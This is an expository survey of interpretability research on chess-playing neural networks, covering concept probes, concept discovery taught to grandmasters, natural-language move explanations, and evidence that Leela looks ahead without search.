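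The type of probe also affected the results. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it almost perfectly. As the reconstruction improved, a linear probe on the compressed numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen. The numbers must still have contained that information, since the network could use them to reconstruct the position with the queen. The accuracy of a probe that was itself a small neural network followed the improvement in reconstruction much more closely.

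For the six concepts above, a linear probe's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the Elo loss. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.92, was the drop in a neural-network probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training. Six concepts are too few to put much trust in the exact figures. Stockfish's network is also far shallower than AlphaZero's, so linear probes may not work equally well on both.

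Another way to test whether a program uses a concept is to look at its behaviour. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combines behavioural tests with probing to study an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, the paper shows that the search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. This fits with the network being trained to imitate the search.

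### Concepts without familiar openings

The probes of AlphaZero were trained and tested on positions from ordinary human games, so they could succeed by detecting familiar arrangements of pieces that happen to go with a concept. Chess960 is a stricter test because it shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start of the game. Memorised openings no longer help, but ideas such as control of the centre still apply.

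In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, and had strong players label them. They studied only one network, the largest from a project on chess without search. Ruoss and colleagues had trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games, so unlike AlphaZero, it did not learn by self-play.

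Probes fitted on standard positions did worse on Chess960 for all six concepts and all three types of probe. For knight outposts (a knight on a secure square deep in enemy territory), the best probe's score fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. For centre control, one probe's score fell only from 70.6% to 69.2%. The abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of between 1 and 12 percentage points, averaging just under 8.

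Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts. Its play supports this, since they report that it falls from grandmaster strength to nearer amateur level in Chess960. The probe results are weaker evidence, because the probes may depend on features of standard positions. Lomasov and colleagues also fitted new probes on Chess960 positions, which should have fixed that problem. Several results got worse, but 240 positions are very few for fitting a probe with over a thousand inputs. The shortage of data may also explain why their neural-network probe did worse than the linear ones, when Pálsson and Björnsson found the reverse with a million positions.

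They also found that concepts become harder to detect as the network gets closer to choosing a move. Accuracy was typically 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 and 50–65% by layer 15, where guessing would score 50%. They describe the later layers as increasingly "alien". AlphaZero's scores for threats and imbalance fell in a similar way, but its scores for most concepts levelled off. The compression experiment shows that a concept can become unreadable to a simple probe while the network still has the information.

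### How much remains unexplained

The r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score, not how much of AlphaZero's evaluation human concepts explain. The weights for material, king safety and the other concepts show how the concepts compare with one another, but the main text of McGrath and colleagues' article gives no figure for how much of AlphaZero's evaluation they explain together.

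*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) tried to predict the evaluations of Stockfish's neural network from the 13 concepts in Stockfish's old handwritten formula. It reports that a weighted sum of these concepts explains less than 50% of the variation. A separate breakdown by concept in the same paper should add up to the same total but comes to about 75%, so the exact share is uncertain. Either way, at least about a quarter of the variation is unexplained. Some of that may come from familiar concepts that the network combines in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

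King safety contributed only about 2%, yet the network judged attacks on the king better than the old handwritten formula did. It seems to assess king safety in its own way, which a probe for the handwritten version mostly fails to detect. A low score can therefore mean that people defined the concept badly.

McGrath and colleagues also looked for structure in AlphaZero's activations without naming any concepts first. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the 256 activations on each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns. They extracted 36 patterns from each of the 20 layers, 720 in total, and tried to interpret each one by looking at where on the board it was strong.

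Some of the patterns were easy to recognise. One in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third layer marked the opponent's diagonal moves of any length. Another in the third layer counted the enemy pieces that could reach each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges. One in layer 18 seemed to mark good squares to move to, but most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. This and the levelling off of the probes around layer 10 suggest that the list of human concepts mainly describes the first half of the network. The second half may be choosing between moves, or computing things that were not on the list.

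Newer methods split activations into many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied one such method to Leela, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to all the main parts of a Leela network. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05.

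Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for some features and checked them. One feature was active exactly where the opponent had a knight. Another seemed to mark squares where the enemy queen threatened checkmate, but the rule held for only 67% of its activations, and the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the rule. Several features may each cover a narrower situation than the rule describes. A feature that fits no rule could be a mixture of familiar ideas or a useful idea that human players lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches for useful ideas that human players lack.

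## Extracting new chess ideas and explaining them to people

The probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* could only detect concepts that someone had already defined. To find ideas that nobody had named, Lisa Schut and colleagues compared lines of play from AlphaZero's search. When the search rates one line above another, the two should differ in something relevant to AlphaZero's choice, so the researchers looked for a pattern in the activations that tracks this difference. Their article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first version 2023), includes an experiment in which four of the world's best players studied the results.

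### From two lines of play to a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that has to help with some task and should contain nothing irrelevant. They represent a concept as a direction v, which gives each activation in a layer a weight. As in a probe, the weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z.

The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, since those are less likely to be elementary.

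For each position, the search supplies the line that AlphaZero would play and an inferior line, one with a lower value or fewer visits. If the two lines come out nearly equal, the researchers drop the pair, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. Otherwise they write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those of the inferior line, and solve this problem:

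make |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ| as small as possible

while keeping v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The condition requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of the concept as the inferior line at every step. Keeping the sum of absolute weights small leaves most weights at zero, as in the probes. The problem is convex, so a solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one.

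Setting every weight to zero solves the formula as written, but that solution is useless. Ruling it out takes a margin, such as requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher. Suppose a layer had only three activations. After the first move they are higher on the preferred line by 2, 1 and −1, and after the second by 2, −1 and 0.5. With a margin of 1, the smallest weights that meet both conditions are v = (0.5, 0, 0). Only the first activation gets any weight because it is higher on the preferred line after both moves, while each of the others is higher after one move and lower after the other.

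AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. If a concept concerns only one player, the condition applies to every second position. Schut and colleagues also add inferior lines that branch off after one move, two moves and so on. Each branch adds conditions, which makes it less likely that a direction fits by accident.

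One of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, and a few dozen conditions on 16,384 weights will nearly always have a solution, even if the lines of play have no idea in common. Finding a direction is therefore weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues recognise that many of their candidates are familiar ideas or apply to only one position, and they use two filters to remove these.

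### Can another network learn it, and is it new?

The first filter tests whether a candidate can be taught. The researchers look for other positions where the same direction v separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. These positions are the concept's prototypes. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It trains on some of them by minimising

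loss = sum over the training prototypes of KL(teacher's policy, student's policy)

where KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they agree exactly. The test is how often the student then picks the teacher's move in prototypes it has not seen.

For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with AlphaZero's play, and improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions. The prototypes may simply be richer training material, so the students' progress can't be attributed only to learning one separate idea. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

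The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through the network and counted the independent directions in the activations, a rough measure of their variety. In layer 19, the human games produced 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's games 8,269. The boards were about equally varied by the same measure (730 and 728), so the extra variety arises inside the network.

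They then tried to rebuild each candidate v from the k main directions in each set of games:

novelty(k) = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

A candidate passed if this was positive for every k tested, which removed another 27.1%. Together, the two filters would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

"Novel" here means that v fits the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. People can already know an idea that is novel in this sense, since grandmasters may understand it but rarely reach positions where it applies. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's games, which may bias the test toward calling them novel. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical test because any description of an idea has to use words for ideas people already have, which makes it hard to judge novelty from the description.

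### Four grandmasters and a bishop move

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held a world title of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed from player to player, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In phase 1, the players looked for the best move in 12 to 16 positions. In phase 2, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The article keeps the individual results anonymous:

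| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

One of the puzzles comes from the ninth move of a game. The grandmaster wanted to develop White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. This reaches the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

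That difference matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points of material for 6. White has no immediate win and keeps developing pieces. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

Provoking a pawn weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them may be new, according to Schut and colleagues. In this concept, a small provocation makes a long-term queen sacrifice work several moves later. A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. On move 21, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn directly in front of White's own king. The sacrifice opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the training and two afterwards, and called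 the idea useful but "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the two positions have in common. To get some idea, they measured how the new direction relates to known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. These links fit both puzzles, but they would also fit many other chess plans.

### What the players may have learned instead

Schut and colleagues compared training networks on prototypes with training them on random AlphaZero positions, but the study of grandmasters had no such control. Nobody tested whether studying unrelated AlphaZero lines would have helped the grandmasters just as much, so their improvement could have several other causes.

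The players may have improved because they got used to the format or because the second set of puzzles was easier. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, but with four per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder by chance. They also say that difficulty varied and that players may have overthought some positions.

The players may instead have learned AlphaZero's general style. After a dozen of its solutions, a strong player will notice that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and often chooses a quiet regrouping move over a direct attack. Guessing moves that fit this style would raise the player's score on *any* set of AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues accept that the training may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, but they argue that players at this level always look for such moves, so priming should affect them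 less than it would affect weaker players. This reasonably answers the worry that the players just searched harder. It is less convincing against the worry that they learned AlphaZero's style, because even a world champion may not have known that style beforehand.

The statistics are also inconclusive. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this significant. The standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The average is still up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so the improvement was probably real. But it is less certain than the article suggests, particularly since concepts studied by the same player are not independent.

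Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept, and they want a larger one. It would be useful to add positions where the idea does not work. Every puzzle in phase 3 was a prototype, so a player who always chose the AlphaZero-like move would never have lost points for it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which a person learns a superhuman chess concept and then predicts how strongly it is present in new positions. Someone who had learned only to prefer strange moves would do badly on this test.

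None of this shows whether AlphaZero uses the direction v when it chooses a move. The direction separates lines that the search preferred from those it didn't, but the article describes no experiment in which the researchers changed the activations along v and checked whether AlphaZero's choice changed. The students, both network and human, learned from AlphaZero's moves and never from v directly, so their progress is evidence only that the prototypes have something learnable in common.

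### Explanations in words

An explanation of a move can be useful without being faithful. Suppose an engine moves a rook to an open file, and a commentator explains that rooks belong on open files. A student who remembers this will play better. But the engine may have chosen the move because its search found a line that wins a pawn eight moves later. One could test this by removing that line from the search tree and checking whether the engine still plays the rook move. Showing that the advice works in other games would not establish why the engine chose this move.

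Research on verbal explanations has mostly tested whether they are useful. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) starts from a small tree of moves, with the engine's best move at each of the player's turns and several strong replies at each of the opponent's. A language model turns the tree into a written plan. People or other language models then try to follow the plan in chess puzzles, and Stockfish evaluates the positions they reach. Cui and colleagues want the text to communicate the engine's strategy faithfully, by which they mean that it should be faithful to the moves in the tree. This does not cover why the engine's evaluation favours the positions at the end of the tree.

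*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system with more direct access to an engine. QUEEN connects a Leela network of 240 million weights to a small language model, which can draw on Leela's activations at every layer while it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connection on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces can give check. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol explain 15,000 positions, discarded explanations that contained illegal moves or mistakes, and trained the model on the rest.

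The next stage resembles AlphaZero's training but uses text instead of numbers. QUEEN analyses the positions after its most promising moves, combines those analyses into one explanation of why the best move is better than the others, and trains on that explanation. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's rating of 2730 in fast games on the website Lichess. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071.

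Bhaskar and colleagues judge the explanations by how strong the recommended moves are, how well QUEEN solves tactical puzzles, and how coherent another language model rates the text. An explanation could do well on all three and still give the wrong reason for a move. QUEEN might pick the move because of a signal in Leela's activations, then write a sensible justification in the style it learned from GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers could test for this because they have access to the activations. If they altered the ones that represent a particular threat, a faithful explanation that mentioned the threat should change along with the move.

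### Testing whether an idea transfers

Language models can usually find some difference between a good position and a bad one. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test whether that difference is related to why the position is good.

The researchers took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gives an advantage of about one pawn and a particular alternative does not. Stockfish played on from both moves along several plausible lines. This gave 12 "positive" boards, which kept the advantage, and 12 "negative" boards, which followed the alternative. The researchers added eight "nearby negatives", which look very much like positive boards because they start with the best move and follow a good line almost to the end, when a weaker move loses the advantage.

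An explanation in this test is a motif, a small Python program that returns True or False for any board. The language model sees four positive and four negative boards and never sees a nearby negative. Press and Golubev then run the motif on eight new boards of each kind:

score = lowest of (accuracy on positives, accuracy on negatives, accuracy on nearby negatives)

In one position, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" was true on the positive boards and false on the negative ones. It was also true on the nearby negatives, where the advantage had disappeared, so it scored poorly. The pawn happened to be on that square after the better move. A motif that is right on seven of eight positives, all eight negatives and two of eight nearby negatives would score 25%.

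Most of the language models' explanations were like the d6 one. One motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that both sides have a queen and at least one rook. A few were much better, such as GPT-5.5's motif that an advanced white bishop attacks a square next to Black's king, which scored 87.5%.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the same language models collect general motifs before they explain any particular move. The model proposes a motif, and the program runs it on 100,000 positions that are good for the player to move and 100,000 that are bad. The measure of a motif f is

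Δ(f) = share of good positions where f is true − share of bad positions where f is true

The motif "ahead in material", for example, is true in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, so Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if Δ is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate one already in the collection. After 100 proposals, a model has between 11 and 44 motifs. To explain a move, BinProp picks those with the highest Δ × fit, where fit is the lower of a motif's accuracies on the positive and negative boards it has been shown. These are the average scores for four of the eight models:

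| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

Across all eight, the average rose from 7.9% to 23.5%. DeepSeek's gain is small enough to be chance.

These scores are still low. Tossing a coin for every board would average about 35%, because it would get around four of eight boards right in each group and 2.8 of eight in the worst group. The comparison is a little unfair to real motifs, because boards in the same group resemble each other. A motif therefore tends to be right or wrong about most of a group at once, and getting one whole group wrong makes the score zero. The averages probably combine good explanations with worthless ones. Choosing the best of each model's selected motifs with knowledge of the answers would raise BinProp's average to 35.6%, so part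 of the problem is picking the right motif for the position.

The ranking formula does not seem to help with this. Because Δ is large for material, "ahead in material" with a fit of only 50% ranks above a subtler motif with a Δ of 12 points and a perfect fit. In a test with four models, choosing at random among the motifs that fitted the shown boards worked about as well as the formula. But dropping the check for fit did serious harm, cutting one model's score from 17.8% to 1.6%. BinProp seems to work mainly because it uses ideas that hold across many positions and discards those that don't match the case at hand.

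A high score doesn't guarantee that a person can use the explanation. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas. One is true if the player can win material by a capture, is pressing a weak pawn, has an advanced passed pawn, or is attacking the king, as long as material and the safety of the player's own pieces meet certain conditions. It separates good boards from bad ones but is hard for a student to use. Opus 5 scored almost as well, and two thirds of its motifs contain a single idea.

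Press and Golubev also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, who made 232 choices. The players preferred BinProp's explanation to the direct one 59.9% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be chance. Two players who saw the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. The study did not test whether the explanations helped them play better afterwards. There is better evidence that the motifs contain real chess knowledge. When Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs, the evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two lines was better.

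### Good ideas that are not the engine's reasons

Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp uses only the engine's moves and evaluations, so it would explain two engines identically if they produced the same lines and evaluations, even if their networks were completely different.

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the experts. Press and Golubev compared that move with three alternatives and found motifs that hold after it but not after the others. A Go player may learn something true from these motifs about why the move is good. However, the motifs can't show why AlphaGo played it, because the continuations and evaluations came from a different program, KataGo.

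Access to an engine's activations does not guarantee a better score. Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, an earlier system, uses probes to rank 21 concepts in Leela's network and has a language model write about the top five. With Fable 5 as the language model, it scored 5.1% in Press and Golubev's test, against 29.6% for BinProp. An adapted version of Cui and colleagues' method scored between 2.4% and 2.8%. The test suits BinProp best because every explanation must be converted into a true-or-false rule about boards several moves later, and a plan for answering the opponent's replies loses much of its content that way. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a commentary is wrong about the engine. Leela may well represent a centralised knight strongly even when the knight isn't what makes the move good.

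### Tactics as readable rules

Researchers can also start with explanations and build a chess player from them. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) write tactics as short logical rules, each of which suggests a move when its pattern matches the position. The fork rule, for instance, suggests a move after which one piece attacks both the enemy king and another enemy piece.

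The patterns came from PAL, a 1992 program that uses inductive logic programming. This technique takes examples of a concept, counterexamples and background facts, and searches for a rule that covers all the examples and none of the counterexamples. For example, it can learn that a knight moves in an L from a few knight moves, a few moves that are not knight moves, and a definition of an L-shaped step. PAL's learning was only partly automatic, since a person had to label the examples it generated. Krishnan and Martens turned seven of its patterns into rules that suggest moves and translated them into Python by hand.

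They tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games. For each suggested move, they calculated how much worse it was than an engine's favourite:

error = |evaluation of the engine's best move − evaluation of the suggested move|

A rule can suggest up to three moves. Its score for a position is the sum of their errors, with the second and third moves counting for less. Its final score is the average over all positions where the rule matches. When Stockfish 14 evaluated the moves, all seven rules did worse than random moves, with averages between 339 and 748 compared with 328 for random moves. When Maia, a network trained to play like a human beginner, evaluated them, five of the seven did better than random.

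The Stockfish result probably makes the rules look worse than they are. The fork rule applies only in positions where a fork is possible, about a third of the total, and a careless move may do more damage there than in a quiet position. Krishnan and Martens averaged the random moves over all positions. A fairer baseline would use random moves in the same positions as each rule. The difference in positions can't explain the whole result, because two of the rules matched 96% of positions and still did somewhat worse than random, at 376 and 379.

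A more basic weakness is that the rules look only one move ahead. A fork is no use if the opponent can take the forking piece, and the rule cannot check for this. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play. They had not yet tested whether people find the rules easy to learn.

Yet reading one of these rules gives a faithful explanation of the moves it suggests, and none of the explanations of AlphaZero, Leela or Stockfish can offer that. The fork rule, for example, suggests a move only because its pattern matches. If researchers fitted such rules to a strong engine's moves, as Krishnan and Martens suggest for future work, the rules would still explain their own suggestions. But they would explain the engine's moves only as far as the engine computes something similar, and agreement on the moves would not be enough to establish that.

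## Evidence that a chess network looks ahead without search

Leela's network solves most tactical puzzles in a single pass, without tree search. It may do this by recognising patterns in the current position, such as a square from which a knight would attack both king and queen. It may also look ahead, computing something about the position two or three moves later and using that to choose its current move.

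A chess network could choose the same moves with or without looking ahead, but looking ahead would leave three signs inside the network. Researchers should be able to find future moves in the activations, and damaging that information should make the network less likely to play the right move. They should also find a route that carries information from the future move to the present one. The first sign is not enough by itself, because a probe can read information that the network doesn't use.

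Even finding a checkmate may not require look-ahead. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can give mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. They found a feature that marks squares defended by Black's rook. When they switched it on for h7, where it had been off, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The network evidently takes defenders into account, but it can tell which pieces defend h7 from the current board, without looking ahead.

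### Puzzles that defeat simple rules

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a Leela transformer for all three signs. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it learned from an earlier network's searches. Like the Chessformer, it has a separate list of activations for each square.

The puzzle set began as 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one move keeps the advantage. A tiny Leela network with 390,000 weights was used to remove the ones that simple rules can solve. A puzzle stayed only if the tiny network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the large network gave each at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was little doubt about how the line would continue. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

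In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. Sacrifices like this are common in the set. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before the filtering.

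### Copying activations from an altered position

The first experiment used activation patching, which measures how much a network's output depends on the activations in one place. For the knight puzzle, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the knight move.
2. Change one detail of the position so that the knight move is no longer good, and record the activations for this altered position.
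3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace the activations on one square with those from the altered position.

If the probability of the knight move drops, the move depended on information held at that square. Repeating this for every square and layer shows where the important information is.

The map is only useful if the altered position is well chosen. An obvious change, such as a new pawn attacking g6, would affect simple rules as well as look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred alterations per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that brought the large network's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly changed the tiny network's evaluation of it. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6, where a piece would block a rook on h4 from the squares beyond.

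They measured the effects in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right move. This scale makes it possible to compare effects across puzzles with different starting values of p.

In the early layers, the most important square was h6, where the two positions differ. In the late layers it was g6, which is also unsurprising because the network computes a move's final score from the squares where the move starts and ends. In the middle layers, however, it was h4, where the rook will arrive two turns later.

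The same pattern held across the whole set of puzzles. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of patching the most important of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. This lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

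So the choice of the knight move depends on information stored at h4. That information could be about the rook's arrival or about something more general, such as h4 being a good square to attack from.

### Removing one attention link

The second experiment looked for the route that information takes from h4 to g6. Each layer of this network has 24 attention heads. Each head separately computes how much information each of the 64 squares takes in from every square, including itself, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights.

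Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, that is from h4 to g6.

They then set that single weight to zero, a method called ablation, and left the network's other 1.5 million or so attention weights unchanged. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head's location also fits the patching results, because the third move's square matters most just before layer 12 and the first move's square dominates after it.

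But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this link is probably one route among several. Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. They suspected that these heads help work out what a piece could do after a future move. One could test this in the knight puzzle by cutting every link out of h4 in the rook heads except the one to d4, where the rook comes from. The network could then still represent the rook move but not what the rook attacks from h4.

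The test used puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Cutting the links in heads for other pieces, or links from a random square, had little effect. This is strong evidence that the information at h4 concerns a particular piece, since a generally important square should matter about equally to all the heads.

### Reading the third move

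The third experiment used a probe to test whether the activations reveal what the third move is. The probe gets the first move's target square, here g6, and gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

Here h_y and h_g6 are the lists of 768 activations on the two squares. The learned tables U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers, and the dot means multiplying the two reduced lists entry by entry and adding the products. An attention head compares two squares in the same way. The square with the highest score is the probe's prediction for the third move's target. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

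Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the probe found the right target square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 15% of the time. This is still well above the 1.6% expected from picking one of the 64 squares at random, presumably because even a random network passes on information about where the pieces are.

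The high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles. Each has a single best line that the network solves with confidence, so there is a definite third move to find. An ordinary position with several reasonable replies might have no such move.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes both players' moves, so the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

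Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe could read that square from the trained network only slightly better than from a random one. The claim that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead is therefore true only in a weak sense.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle is of type 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In type 123, all three squares differ. The results depended heavily on the type:

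| Type | What happens | Attention heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the next move goes elsewhere | Mainly head 12 in layer 12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on the same square | Two heads in layer 11 |
| 122 | The solver captures the piece that just replied | None |
| 123 | Three different squares | None |

Jenner and colleagues had already noticed that their effects were weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. The result for the single attention link was reversed in those puzzles, where removing the head's other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the link. The best-known evidence for look-ahead therefore comes mainly from puzzles with sacrifices. Cruz also found that this head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more otherwise.

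The head can also work at more than one point in the line. When a capture on the same square comes at the third and fourth moves, the head can carry information from the fifth move's square back to the first move's square. A rule learned only for the next two turns would not do this, so the network seems to reuse at least part of the mechanism at different depths.

Cruz then asked whether the network represents more than one line. The test needed positions with two plausible first moves, each followed by a clear continuation, and the solver's four target squares across the two lines all had to be different. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the square of either line's third move often made the network more likely to play the other line's first move. The network therefore has information about later moves in both lines at once.

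The result shows that the third move in each line supports that line's first move, but not that the network compares the two outcomes and picks the better one, as a search would. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so anything that weakens B makes the other moves more likely even without such a comparison.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. For each position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two top-ranked moves. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features. The overlap was smaller when the network scored one move clearly higher, and larger when both moves started from the same square. In one case, they traced a chain of features that included a future move. So the network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel, then choose between them by their final scores.

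### What the chess experiments leave open

Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along a single line, in some positions. They do not describe the full procedure the network uses, and nobody has shown that it has a general one that could take any position, try out moves and replies, and evaluate where they lead. The differences between Cruz's puzzle types make a single procedure less likely. The network may instead have several partial mechanisms that each suit a common kind of tactic.

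The experiments also provide little evidence about quiet positions. The puzzles are a small and unusual selection, and the filtering removed those that simple rules could solve. In a position where White has five sensible developing moves, the network may not represent any future move. This would be hard to check because there is no single correct line to look for.

The selection also excluded puzzles that the network fails to solve. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the same three signs of look-ahead on some of those puzzles, so look-ahead does not guarantee the right move.

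A harder problem is that there is no sharp line between "pattern" and "look-ahead". Suppose the network learned a very general pattern in training. When a sacrifice on one square opens a line to the king, the network marks the square from which a rook can use that line and counts that square in favour of the sacrifice. Such a network could pass all three tests. Cruz admits that the experiments can't tell real planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing positions unlike those in training or chess with slightly changed rules. A memorised pattern should fail these tests more often than a procedure that works out where the pieces can go.

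I would not say the dispute is empty, though. 

Even this general pattern would use information about a future move, which is all Jenner and colleagues mean by look-ahead. How far the mechanism extends beyond familiar tactics is still unknown.

### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have made more progress with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

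The network in these studies, a 2019 design called DRC, learned from reward alone, with no built-in planner, tree search or model of the rules. It has three convolutional layers, runs through them three times before each step, and keeps its activations from one step to the next. It solves more puzzles when researchers make it wait a few steps at the start, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

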